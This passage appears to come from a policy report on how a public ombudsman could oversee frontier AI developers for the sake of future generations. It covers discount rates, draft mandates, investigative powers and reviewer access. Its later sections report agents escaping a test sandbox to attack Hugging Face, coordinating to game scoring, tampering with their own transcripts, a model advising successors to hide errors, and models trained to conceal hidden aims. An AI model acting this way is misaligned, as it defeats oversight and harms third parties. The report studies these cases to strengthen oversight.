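| 1% | 1 in 10 | No limit | 6.1 | No |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | No limit | 0.006 | Yes |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | Year 30 | 0 | Yes |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% divides the expected harm by 2.7. Lowering the probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 divides it by 1,000, and applying the cut-off date removes it completely. The discount rate matters more the further away the harm is, but the harm would have to be about 235 years away for the difference between 1% and 3% to matter as much as a hundredfold disagreement over probability.

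A cut-off is harder to notice when it removes only part of a continuing harm. Suppose a harm begins in year 50 and causes the same loss every year forever. If the company stops counting after year 125, it leaves out about 11% of the discounted total at a 3% discount rate, but 47% at a 1% rate. A company could therefore advertise its low rate as a sign of concern for the future while excluding nearly half the harm with a cut-off date disclosed only in a footnote.

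Frontier developers seldom state a discount rate, because their frameworks rely on thresholds. Instead, they decide how much future harms count when they choose which harms to list and how far ahead to look. A harm left off the list gets no weight, just as if it fell after a cut-off date. Anthropic's practice of assessing its models as they stand and assessing again in three to six months may similarly leave out a danger that builds up over several generations of models.

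Developers also choose what to compare their own risk with. thezvi approves of Anthropic's August report covering both the total risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk its models add given that other developers' models exist. Reporting both matters because, if five developers each handed their research to their models, each could truthfully say that its own decision added little risk.

### Whether later people count for less

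Moral philosophers broadly agree that welfare shouldn't count for less just because it comes later. Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, treats distance in time as morally neutral. Later effects are often less certain, and later people may be richer, but a planner can adjust for those facts directly. If the planner discounts for time instead, a waste leak that is certain to happen in 2300 is discounted as if it were doubtful.

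In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen suggests that philosophers may have neglected reasons that depend on who is acting. Parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near descendants over people in the 25th century. Mogensen takes from Parfit the objection that this gives no reason to discount grave harms. A father may pay for his daughter's education instead of a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's well to save on her fees. The objection seems strong for AI, where the worry is mostly about endangering later people rather than failing to benefit them.

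Another argument is that if most voters care less about the distant future, perhaps a democratic government should do as they wish. According to Healthcare Economist's summary of a 1992 paper by Tyler Cowen and Parfit, they reply that this is not an ethical argument, because the people who lose by it are future generations, who had no vote on the discount rate.

A better reason to keep a small discount is that without one, a tiny yearly gain to everyone who will ever live could justify severe hardship today. Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5%, which on its own makes welfare a century away count for about 61% as much as the same welfare now. For projects that span generations, they also want officials to show the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. An AI oversight body could demand the same timeline from a developer without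 first settling the philosophical dispute over discounting.

### Very small chances

When a possible harm is enormous, the decision can depend on a very small probability. If the harm in the invented case were 100,000 instead of 100, a chance of about 1 in 122,000 would be enough to cancel the benefit at a 1% rate. A commissioner who disliked the plan could claim the chance was 1 in 100,000, the company could claim it was 1 in a million, and neither could prove it. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 122,000 by testing alone, the company would need about 365,000 independent trials without a failure. That is impossible, because each trial would require handing over AI research and then waiting 50 years.

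The commissioner can't ignore unlikely disasters either. Freeman and Groom point out that even a small chance of disaster significantly affects a project's social value, because help is worth most to a society that has become much poorer.

It is more useful to ask what probability would change the decision. With the original harm of 100, the break-even chance is about 1 in 122 at a 1% rate and 1 in 46 at 3%. The company then has to show only that the real chance is below the break-even figure, and the commissioner can check whether its evidence is strong enough. For a harm of 100,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be, so the company would do better to show that it could still reverse the handover.

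### Three draft mandates

A legislature could turn each standard into a paragraph of law. One way to test the wording for vagueness is to ask whether two careful investigators with the same file would reach the same finding. A procedural mandate might read:

> Before a developer lets AI systems direct research that its staff would otherwise direct, it shall record what harm this could cause within 10, 50 and 100 years, including harm from later systems that the research produces. The Commissioner shall report whether the developer made this record before the decision and whether those who decided had read it.

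Two investigators would usually agree on the answer. The doubtful word is "direct", because the invented company's researchers still read a weekly summary and could claim that this amounts to directing the work. The law could define the word, for example by asking whether a person approved each experiment. But no definition would stop the company from writing "we foresee no harm" three times. A reasoned mandate would make that answer harder to give:

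> The Commissioner shall report whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion about harm to people alive now or later. The developer shall state the harms it considered, the period it covered, the probabilities and discount rate it used, and the alternative it used for comparison. The Commissioner shall identify any assumption that would reverse the decision if it changed within the range the evidence allows. The Commissioner shall not supply reasons that the developer did not give.

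The word "supports" is vague and probably has to stay vague, much as "reasonable" has in Canadian law. The duty to identify decisive assumptions narrows its meaning. In the invented case, two investigators could disagree about how models' aims drift and still both report that the decision reverses between a 1% and a 3% discount rate. The phrase "the range the evidence allows" is weak because, if the range is wide enough, nearly every long-term decision reverses and the commissioner would criticise all of them. The guidance that goes with the law would have to set some ranges in advance, starting with the discount rate.

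A substantive mandate can be very short:

> The Commissioner shall report whether a developer's decision exposes future generations to an unacceptable risk.

Two investigators could disagree about what "exposes", "future generations" and "unacceptable" mean. The legislature could replace the last part with "a chance above 1 in 10,000, within 100 years, that people can no longer take back control of AI research". That wording is far clearer, but the investigators would then disagree about whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the file might not help them decide.

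The reasoned mandate is therefore the best starting point, provided it includes the procedural mandate's fixed dates, so that a developer can't choose its own cut-off. Under this combined mandate, a commissioner could report that the invented company had not shown its plan to be safe for people in 2076, while elected legislators would still decide how much risk those people should bear.

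## Legal power to investigate a private company

A developer can ignore a commissioner's letter unless a law requires it to reply. METR read Anthropic's internal papers because Anthropic agreed to show them, but an official whose findings may embarrass a company can't rely on such consent and so needs legal powers of investigation. There are at least seven of these powers, and legislatures often grant only some of them.

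### Seven powers and what each could find

| Power | What it could reveal about the invented company | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry on the official's own initiative | That the company plans to hand its research to its models, after a hint in a job advert | The official waits for a complaint from someone who knows about the plan |
| Compelling documents | The minutes, the staff's risk estimate and earlier drafts of it | The company chooses what to send |
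| Questioning staff under oath | Why the estimate fell between two drafts | The official has only what people wrote down |
| Entering premises | Whether anyone still reads the weekly summary | The company describes its own routine |
| Testing systems | Whether the models sabotage experiments | The official relies on the company's own tests |
| Protecting informants | That a manager told staff to shorten the summary | Employees who know keep quiet |
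| Penalising refusal | Records the company would otherwise hold back | Orders for documents, interviews and access become requests |

Questioning people can settle things that documents leave open. For example, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five surveyed employees. An official with the power to question staff could have asked them directly.

Informants make the power to demand documents more useful, because officials can demand only the records they suspect exist. A company ordered to produce its "risk assessments" may comply in good faith without mentioning a chat channel where researchers complained about those assessments. An engineer at the company could tell officials about the channel so that they can demand its records too.

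Entering premises is legally the most delicate of the seven powers. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, although they need less evidence to get one than the police would. An AI overseer in California would probably face a similar rule. But entry matters less at a software company than at a mine, since most of the evidence is on servers and can be obtained through an order for documents.

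### A Canadian ombudsperson who could only ask

The Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise (CORE) could open inquiries into private companies but could not compel anyone to take part. It dealt with alleged human rights abuses abroad by Canadian mining, oil and gas, and clothing companies. The people it served, in places such as Xinjiang and Bangladesh, had no vote in Canada and little influence over the companies. People in 2060 are in a somewhat similar position in relation to today's AI developers, except that they cannot submit complaints.

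When trade minister François-Philippe Champagne announced the ombudsperson's office in January 2018, he told companies that full cooperation was "not optional" and committed the government to giving the ombudsperson "all the tools required" to deal with any that refused (*Announcement by the Honourable François-Philippe Champagne, Minister of International Trade*, 2018). Global News reported that he also said he was prepared to use existing authority to compel documents. A government web page, quoted in the Allard International Justice and Human Rights Clinic's *CORE Powers* (2020), was more explicit, promising tools "including the compelling of witnesses and documents".

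The published mandate of the Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise allowed the office to review complaints, start reviews on its own initiative, offer mediation, and advise companies and the minister, but listed no power to compel anyone to do anything.

The government knowingly left the office without the power to compel cooperation. A legal review it had commissioned warned that the office's effectiveness "may be compromised" without that power. According to the review, legislation would be the best solution, but the government could also grant the powers by appointing the ombudsperson as a commissioner under the existing Inquiries Act. The Canadian Network for Corporate Accountability's *A brief history of the Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise (CORE)* (2020) reports that the review stayed secret until somebody leaked it in 2021. The government had told the network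 in November 2020 that it would not grant the powers.

The network, which had campaigned for the office for over a decade, blames industry pressure. The law firm Fasken (2019) reported that the Mining Association of Canada considered joint fact-finding a more effective and appropriate tool. This argument has some merit, because a company may well tell a partner things it would hide from an accuser, but joint fact-finding works only if the company wants to find the facts.

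### What the office managed without the power

CORE published its first investigation report in March 2024, on Dynasty Gold, a Vancouver exploration company with a majority interest in a mine in Xinjiang, China. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a ministerial briefing, the office concluded that a human rights abuse had more likely than not occurred at the mine and that Dynasty had not taken part in good faith. The company said the report was full of errors.

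An ombudsman can reach a finding against an uncooperative company, but the finding is easier to dispute if the company never had to produce its files. *Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise Publishes First Final Investigation Report*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, calls the ombudsperson's report a significant milestone that also highlights the limits of the office's fact-finding powers.

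Publicity gave the ombudsperson, Sheri Meyerhoffer, some bargaining power. In August 2023 she publicly named the clothing company Ralph Lauren. According to Global News, she said that if the company had cooperated early on, the complainants would have accepted confidential mediation without naming it. A well-known clothing brand has more to lose from such an announcement than a mining company that few shoppers have heard of. One such mining company, GobiMin, did not provide information showing that it had taken proper steps when it sold its interest in a Xinjiang mine.

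The office could also recommend that the government withdraw trade support from a company, but only if the company had acted in bad faith during the review or its follow-up. The campaign group MiningWatch Canada calls this a broken promise, because it had expected the abuse itself to be enough. But the minister's 2018 speech had already mentioned bad faith as the condition, so the government seems to have delivered roughly what he announced. Oddly, a company that cooperated but was found to have used forced labour was safer from this penalty than an innocent company that ignored the office's letters.

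The office completed few cases. In March 2024 it had 22 active complaints, eight of them at the investigation stage. Vanguardia's *Canadá elimina el organismo de control de derechos humanos* counts only five investigations in six years, with formal recommendations against two companies, so the two figures may be based on different definitions of an investigation. In December 2024 the Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise (2024) closed a complaint about wages at the Bangladeshi suppliers of Mark's, a clothing chain, without making any recommendations.

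The last interim ombudsperson's term ended in May 2025, and the government did not appoint a successor. Without an ombudsperson, the remaining staff could not move cases forward, and at least 36 complaints were waiting for decisions a year later, according to the Canadian Network for Corporate Accountability (2026). On 11 June 2026, the government announced that it had eliminated the office (Human Rights Watch, *Canada Delivers a Blow to Corporate Accountability*, 2026).

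Prime Minister Mark Carney said the office had fully completed only one investigation since 2019. His foreign ministry said the office duplicated others with better records, such as a contact point set up under guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Activists had pushed for CORE partly because they considered that contact point ineffective. According to Narcity's *Advocates attack Carney government's elimination of ombudsperson for forced labour*, a leading campaigner said the office had apparently been "set up to fail".

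He has a good case, since the government withheld the power to compel documents, left the post empty and then cited the poor results. But that power would not have fixed everything. According to Federal Court of Canada records, the office took 15 months after accepting a complaint about Bangladeshi garment workers to finish its initial assessment, which comes before any full investigation. A Canadian order also probably could not have reached a mine manager in Xinjiang, though it could have reached Dynasty's files in Vancouver.

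An AI overseer would benefit more from the same legal power to investigate. A developer mostly controls its own minutes, logs and models, and many of the people who produced them work in one office. If CORE's experience applies to AI at all, an overseer without that power would have to rely on publicly embarrassing companies over decisions that few customers would understand.

### The ombudsman behind the lender

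The World Bank Group's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, or CAO, deals with companies without needing any power over them. The bank set it up in 1999 to hear complaints about projects backed by its private-sector arms, mainly the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which lends to and invests in companies. If a plantation company takes IFC money and its neighbours lose their land, the neighbours can complain to CAO.

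CAO can mediate between the two sides. It can also investigate whether the IFC followed its own environmental and social rules when it chose and supervised the company. CAO's staff can read the IFC's files and question its employees. The files often contain what the company told the IFC as its lender, so CAO learns a good deal about the company's conduct without issuing it an order.

This can work on a large scale. In 2009 CAO found that the IFC had broken its own procedures when it financed Wilmar, a huge palm-oil trader. The World Bank's president then suspended new palm-oil investments across the whole group until it had a new strategy in 2011. A subpoena could not have stopped those investments, because it only produces evidence.

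A lender can also reject criticism from its oversight body. In 2013 CAO criticised the IFC over a coal power station at Mundra in western India, where fishing communities said the plant had damaged their livelihoods. The IFC's management disputed much of the report. The villagers sued the IFC in the United States and won a Supreme Court ruling in 2019 that the IFC did not have absolute immunity, but lower courts later dismissed their case.

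Frontier developers depend on other organisations too, including cloud companies, chip makers, investors and government customers. A government that buys AI services could require suppliers to open their files to an ombudsman. It wouldn't need a new investigative statute, which is useful where the legislature can't pass one. But the power lasts only as long as the contract, and a developer with many customers could drop a government whose ombudsman asked difficult questions about long-term risks, much as the IFC's clients can find another bank.

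### Which powers AI law already grants

Several laws now make developers accountable to governments, and California's government has proposed going further. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Strongest means of finding things out | Does it reach later generations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law; fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and test models | Partly, through loss of control |
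| EU AI Act, Article 77 | Law | Rights bodies can obtain documents on high-risk systems | Hardly |
| California SB 53 | Law | Developers must report incidents and risks from internal use | Only if a single catastrophe causes the harm |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; much of the work still to come | Approved outsiders assess AI systems | Depends on standards not yet written |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers must report incidents | Only through severe harms |
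| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | No legal duty |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Licensed verifiers report to the state | Partly, through limits on AI that designs AI |

### Europe's power to demand and test

The European Commission has the widest powers in force. The EU AI Act puts it in charge of general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from their developers. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a risk across Europe, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

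Since August 2026, a developer that ignores a demand, answers misleadingly or refuses access has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can open an investigation without a complaint, and European whistleblower law protects people who report breaches. Of the seven powers, the Act's articles on model developers omit questioning under oath and searching offices.

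These powers could, in principle, cover some long-term risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to society as a whole and sets no time limit, and the accompanying code of practice requires developers who sign it to assess risks including loss of control. The definition doesn't mention people not yet born, so an official could comply with it fully while considering only the next few years.

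The Act mainly covers models that developers place on the European market. This is a bigger obstacle in the invented case, because the company's research models might never go on sale. The Commission would then have to show that the handover affected the safety of another model that did go on sale, and the company's lawyers would contest each step of that argument.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act applies to existing public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including some ombudsmen. It gives them access to the documents the Act requires for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, schooling and policing. If the documents don't show whether a system has violated someone's rights, the body can ask the national market regulator to organise a test of the system.

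Ireland designated its children's ombudsman as one of these bodies in November 2024, and the office has since found gaps in the Irish bill that applies the Act. OCO's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) asks that market regulators be required to notify such bodies of serious incidents, within a time limit and with a minimum amount of detail. The right to request documents is of little use to the office if it hasn't heard about the incident. The submission also points out that the word "children" appears in the draft scheme only as part of the office's name.

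Drafters can leave out even children, who have an ombudsman to complain for them, so they will probably also leave out people born in 2060. Article 77 wouldn't apply to the hypothetical company anyway, because a plan to automate AI research isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The article is still a useful model for a legislature because it gives existing offices access to AI documents, and those offices already have staff and know how to investigate.

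### What California, Illinois and New York require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, mostly relies on requiring companies to report information to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report's contributors know the subject well but have a stake in it. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' reports under the law.

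A developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and must report to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the requirement covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Campaigners want a lower threshold that would cover the 2026 hacking incidents.

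Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The invented company's handover is that kind of use, so an official in Sacramento might learn of it before the public did. The California Legislature's bill text exempts these assessments from public-records requests, which makes companies more willing to be frank but prevents a journalist from checking whether the official had read them.

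SB 53 gives the state limited means of checking what developers report. It protects certain employees who report dangers, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to enter a developer's offices, question its staff or test its models. The Attorney General can use general state powers to subpoena documents in an investigation, and can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Because the law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue.

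An attorney general with such powers might not use them. The Allard International Justice and Human Rights Clinic found that, as of 2020, California's attorney general had never sought an injunction under a 2010 state law on forced labour in supply chains, although an analysis five years after the law was signed concluded that 69% of the companies it covered were not complying. The current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more willing to act on AI. CalMatters reported that he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

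SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a single event, such as an explosion, that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. A loss of human control over research that unfolded over twenty years would not qualify, because no one moment would count as the event. The law therefore protects people in 2060 from sudden catastrophes that would also hurt people today, but does little to protect them from gradual ones.

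In September 2026 California also enacted SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations, outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must act on their selection and regulation by 1 January 2028. The final version is milder than the earlier drafts shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). One draft would have created a legal presumption that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care, which could have made them harder to sue. Another would have created a state AI standards and safety commission. The summary of the final version includes neither provision.

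AB 1405, a companion law, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Together, the two laws build a profession that could check developers. What the state asks these auditors to assess will determine whether they consider long-term risks. The state has time to get this right because most of the standards don't exist yet.

Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act are similar to California's SB 53, though New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company that signed it could refuse to answer a question without breaking any law.

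### California's November recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments, he ordered state agencies to reconsider several of the same ideas. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and his office released it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including the AI governance researcher Gillian Hadfield.

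The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main proposals, and CalMatters gives more of the detail:

- **Standards.** The state would set baseline rules on safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international standards. At present, companies write their own frameworks.
- **Verifiers.** Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license them and could revoke the licence of one that lacked expertise or independence. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies itself.
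- **Incident reports.** More kinds of incident would count, and developers would have 48 hours to report critical ones.
- **Shutdown.** Developers of large systems would have to show that they can turn their models off, and the state could order them to do so in an emergency.
- **AI that designs AI.** The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
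- **Whistleblowers.** Legal protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- **Public computing.** A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service for research.

The verifiers would fill the largest gap in SB 53. They would turn the state's standards into tests, get enough access to the models to run those tests, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would get much of what a power to test systems provides without having to hire all the testers. Regulators would still depend on what the verifiers thought to look for, and the published summaries don't mention a power for the state to question a company's staff under oath.

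To use the shutdown power, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order, update its safety guidance and record the lessons.

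These limits make the power easier to defend in court but less useful against dangers that develop slowly. In the hypothetical case, there would be no emergency in any particular week. An official might argue that the handover creates a serious risk of losing control, but a judge would want to know why the risk had become urgent at that particular time.

The cap on recursive self-improvement suits the hypothetical case better, because the state could set a limit before anything went wrong. But if the cap covers only models that design successors "without human input", the company will cite its researchers and their weekly summary as human input. The duty to disclose computing power is harder to evade. If the company reported that automated research used 10% of its computing power in one year, 35% the next and 70% the year after, an overseer would see research being handed over to automated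 systems while there was still time to ask about it, even if managers had approved each step separately.

The recommendations need legislation to become law, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Anthropic welcomed the report's progress on independent evaluation. The report deals only with catastrophic risk, so it is relevant to later generations mainly where it recommends limits on automated research or safeguards against loss of control. It doesn't propose an official to protect those generations.

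### A commission that could open its own files

Another Californian proposal would give investigative powers to a public body. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. Its seven appointed members would need expertise in fields such as AI technology, AI safety or corporate governance. The commission could conduct investigations and audits, issue emergency orders, certify evaluators and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a company's AI capabilities.

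The penalties would be hard for companies to treat as a routine business expense. Fines could reach 20% of a company's revenue from California for some violations, and executives could owe up to $1 million for each knowing violation. Some wilful conduct would carry two to six years in prison. The commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year to run, and the companies would pay most of it.

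Each company would have to submit a yearly plan for preventing several kinds of harm, including loss of human control. The commission could use this requirement to ask the hypothetical company about its handover, and could investigate if the plan seemed inadequate. A yearly plan still encourages companies to think one year ahead, so the initiative would need to state what period the plan must cover.

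The commission would also cover only companies that do substantial AI research and development in California. The analysts warn that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response. A developer that moved its researchers to Texas might no longer be covered, even if it kept selling the same models to Californians.

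## What reviewers need to see inside a developer

A commissioner with full legal powers would still have to decide what to look at. The invented company might hold millions of pages of records and dozens of versions of each model, and reviewing each file takes staff time and may expose a trade secret. Reviewers therefore need to know how much each deeper level of access would help them assess long-term risks.

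### Six levels of access

| Access | What a reviewer could check about the invented company | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether its framework mentions harms beyond the next few years | Whether managers follow the framework |
| A model, through an interface | Whether today's model sabotages experiments in a test | Why it behaves well, and how its successors will behave |
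| Model internals and training data | Whether training rewarded a hidden aim | How the company uses the model |
| Internal records | How much research the models do, and what managers read before they approved the plan | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Whether anyone still reads the weekly summary | What staff don't know or are afraid to mention |
| Continuous presence | Whether people's part in the research shrinks from month to month | What the tenth generation of models will be like |

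SaferAI's researchers worked at the first level when they scored companies' frameworks from published documents alone.

At the next level, reviewers question the model much as a paying customer would, through an interface the company controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, reports that most outside evaluations have worked this way. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability that a model has today, but not who, if anyone, at the hypothetical company checks the model's work.

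Internal records can overturn a conclusion that looks sound from outside. METR's autumn study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving included test scores from models the company had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores ruled that argument out. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

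Anthropic had already published an estimate with its Haiku 5.5 model that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small, but it shows that public evidence can lag behind the newest models. The invented company's researchers could lose track of their models' work months before any of it reached a customer.

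Employees can explain what the records mean, although they may misjudge their own work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Staff were probably more reliable on the plainer question of how AI contributed to research. They told METR that progress still came mostly from people using AI as an assistant, rather than from fully autonomous AI contributions.

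A reviewer who stays can also compare one month with the next, which matters a good deal for a handover in small steps.

### Four teams and a model with a hidden aim

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether deeper access helps reviewers find something that a model conceals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, they trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes that didn't need any. The researchers also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

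Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the aim.

Three successes and one failure are only limited evidence in favour of deeper access. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the one with less access. The teams also knew that they were looking for something, whereas a real reviewer would have to decide how long to keep searching a model that might have nothing hidden in it.

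*AuditBench* (2026), a larger successor by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, describes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools and did best with those that needed only conversation with the model. Tools for examining a model's internals helped in some cases. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but helped the agent little, perhaps because it used them badly. A reviewer with deep access but poor methods might therefore learn little more than one who can only converse with the model.

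Both experiments looked for an aim in a finished model. The worry in the invented case is that a model will influence its successors, and there is a small real example of a model trying to do this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training, advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. To find out whether such advice had any effect, reviewers would need the training data for both the model and its successor, and a record of how each piece got there.

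### The first reviewers to work inside

An embedded assessment gives outsiders nearly the same access as employees, usually in the developer's own offices. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models was one of the intermediate steps that came before this. METR drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Because Anthropic supplied the evidence, METR mostly saw what it knew to ask for or what the company thought to offer.

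In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer. It found several previously unknown weaknesses, which is a good result for one person in three weeks and suggests that an outside review was overdue. But a three-week review of some of the systems can't establish how many weaknesses remain in the rest.

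At about the same time, METR conducted a broader but shallower assessment of four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected that to change substantially within months.

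This exercise examined companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically. Both features suit the assessment of long-term risk, because a company's practices last longer than any one model. The companies also had no right to approve the final report.

The companies could still limit it in other ways. METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before that company approved the use of its private information, so a reader who sees four names can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew. The companies could also remove or anonymise their own private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim to protect its working relationships, if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and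 its openness about these compromises is unusual. An ombudsman with legal powers would have less need to compromise.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws, some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

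About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, so they could cheat on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

OpenAI first planned for the researchers to spend two days in its offices. After they raised questions about how the company had put together its data and whether the data were complete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. The extra time let them correct at least one basic mistake, which a team that left after two days would have published. On their third visit, the researchers learned that a term they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name, usually one that had helped organise much of the activity.

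The three researchers had about 1,300 long transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Each person would have had to read about 72 a day to finish in those six days. Instead, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. Mother Jones reported that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI analysts' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

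An overseer of automated research would face this problem every day. Its staff could not read everything the models wrote, so they would need other models to read it for them, and would have to check those models too. They could partly do this by reading a small random sample in full and comparing their notes with the AI summary. If the summary misses something important in three of thirty transcripts, the reviewers have a rough idea of how often it does so elsewhere.

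The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. The agents had studied how to tamper with the records of their own actions, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, though only on a small scale. If models do most of a company's research, they will probably write most of its records too. Reviewers would then need some records that the models cannot alter.

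OpenAI also limited the investigation by choosing the dates and excluding its own response to the incident, including its planned fixes. Charnock and colleagues add that the researchers could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the company's infrastructure. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI's managers had responded well, which is closer to what an ombudsman would want to know.

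The public report runs to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could remove any non-public information from it except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, except where noted, nothing else important to its conclusions was missing. It also acknowledged that, while drafting, it had considered whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

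A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates American air crashes and doesn't depend on airlines to invite it back.

While this investigation was under way, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI for a separate three-week test of its monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but worked with an escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the researchers had no right to reveal where OpenAI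 had made cuts. The company said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes, as a reviewer who stayed in the building could have.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

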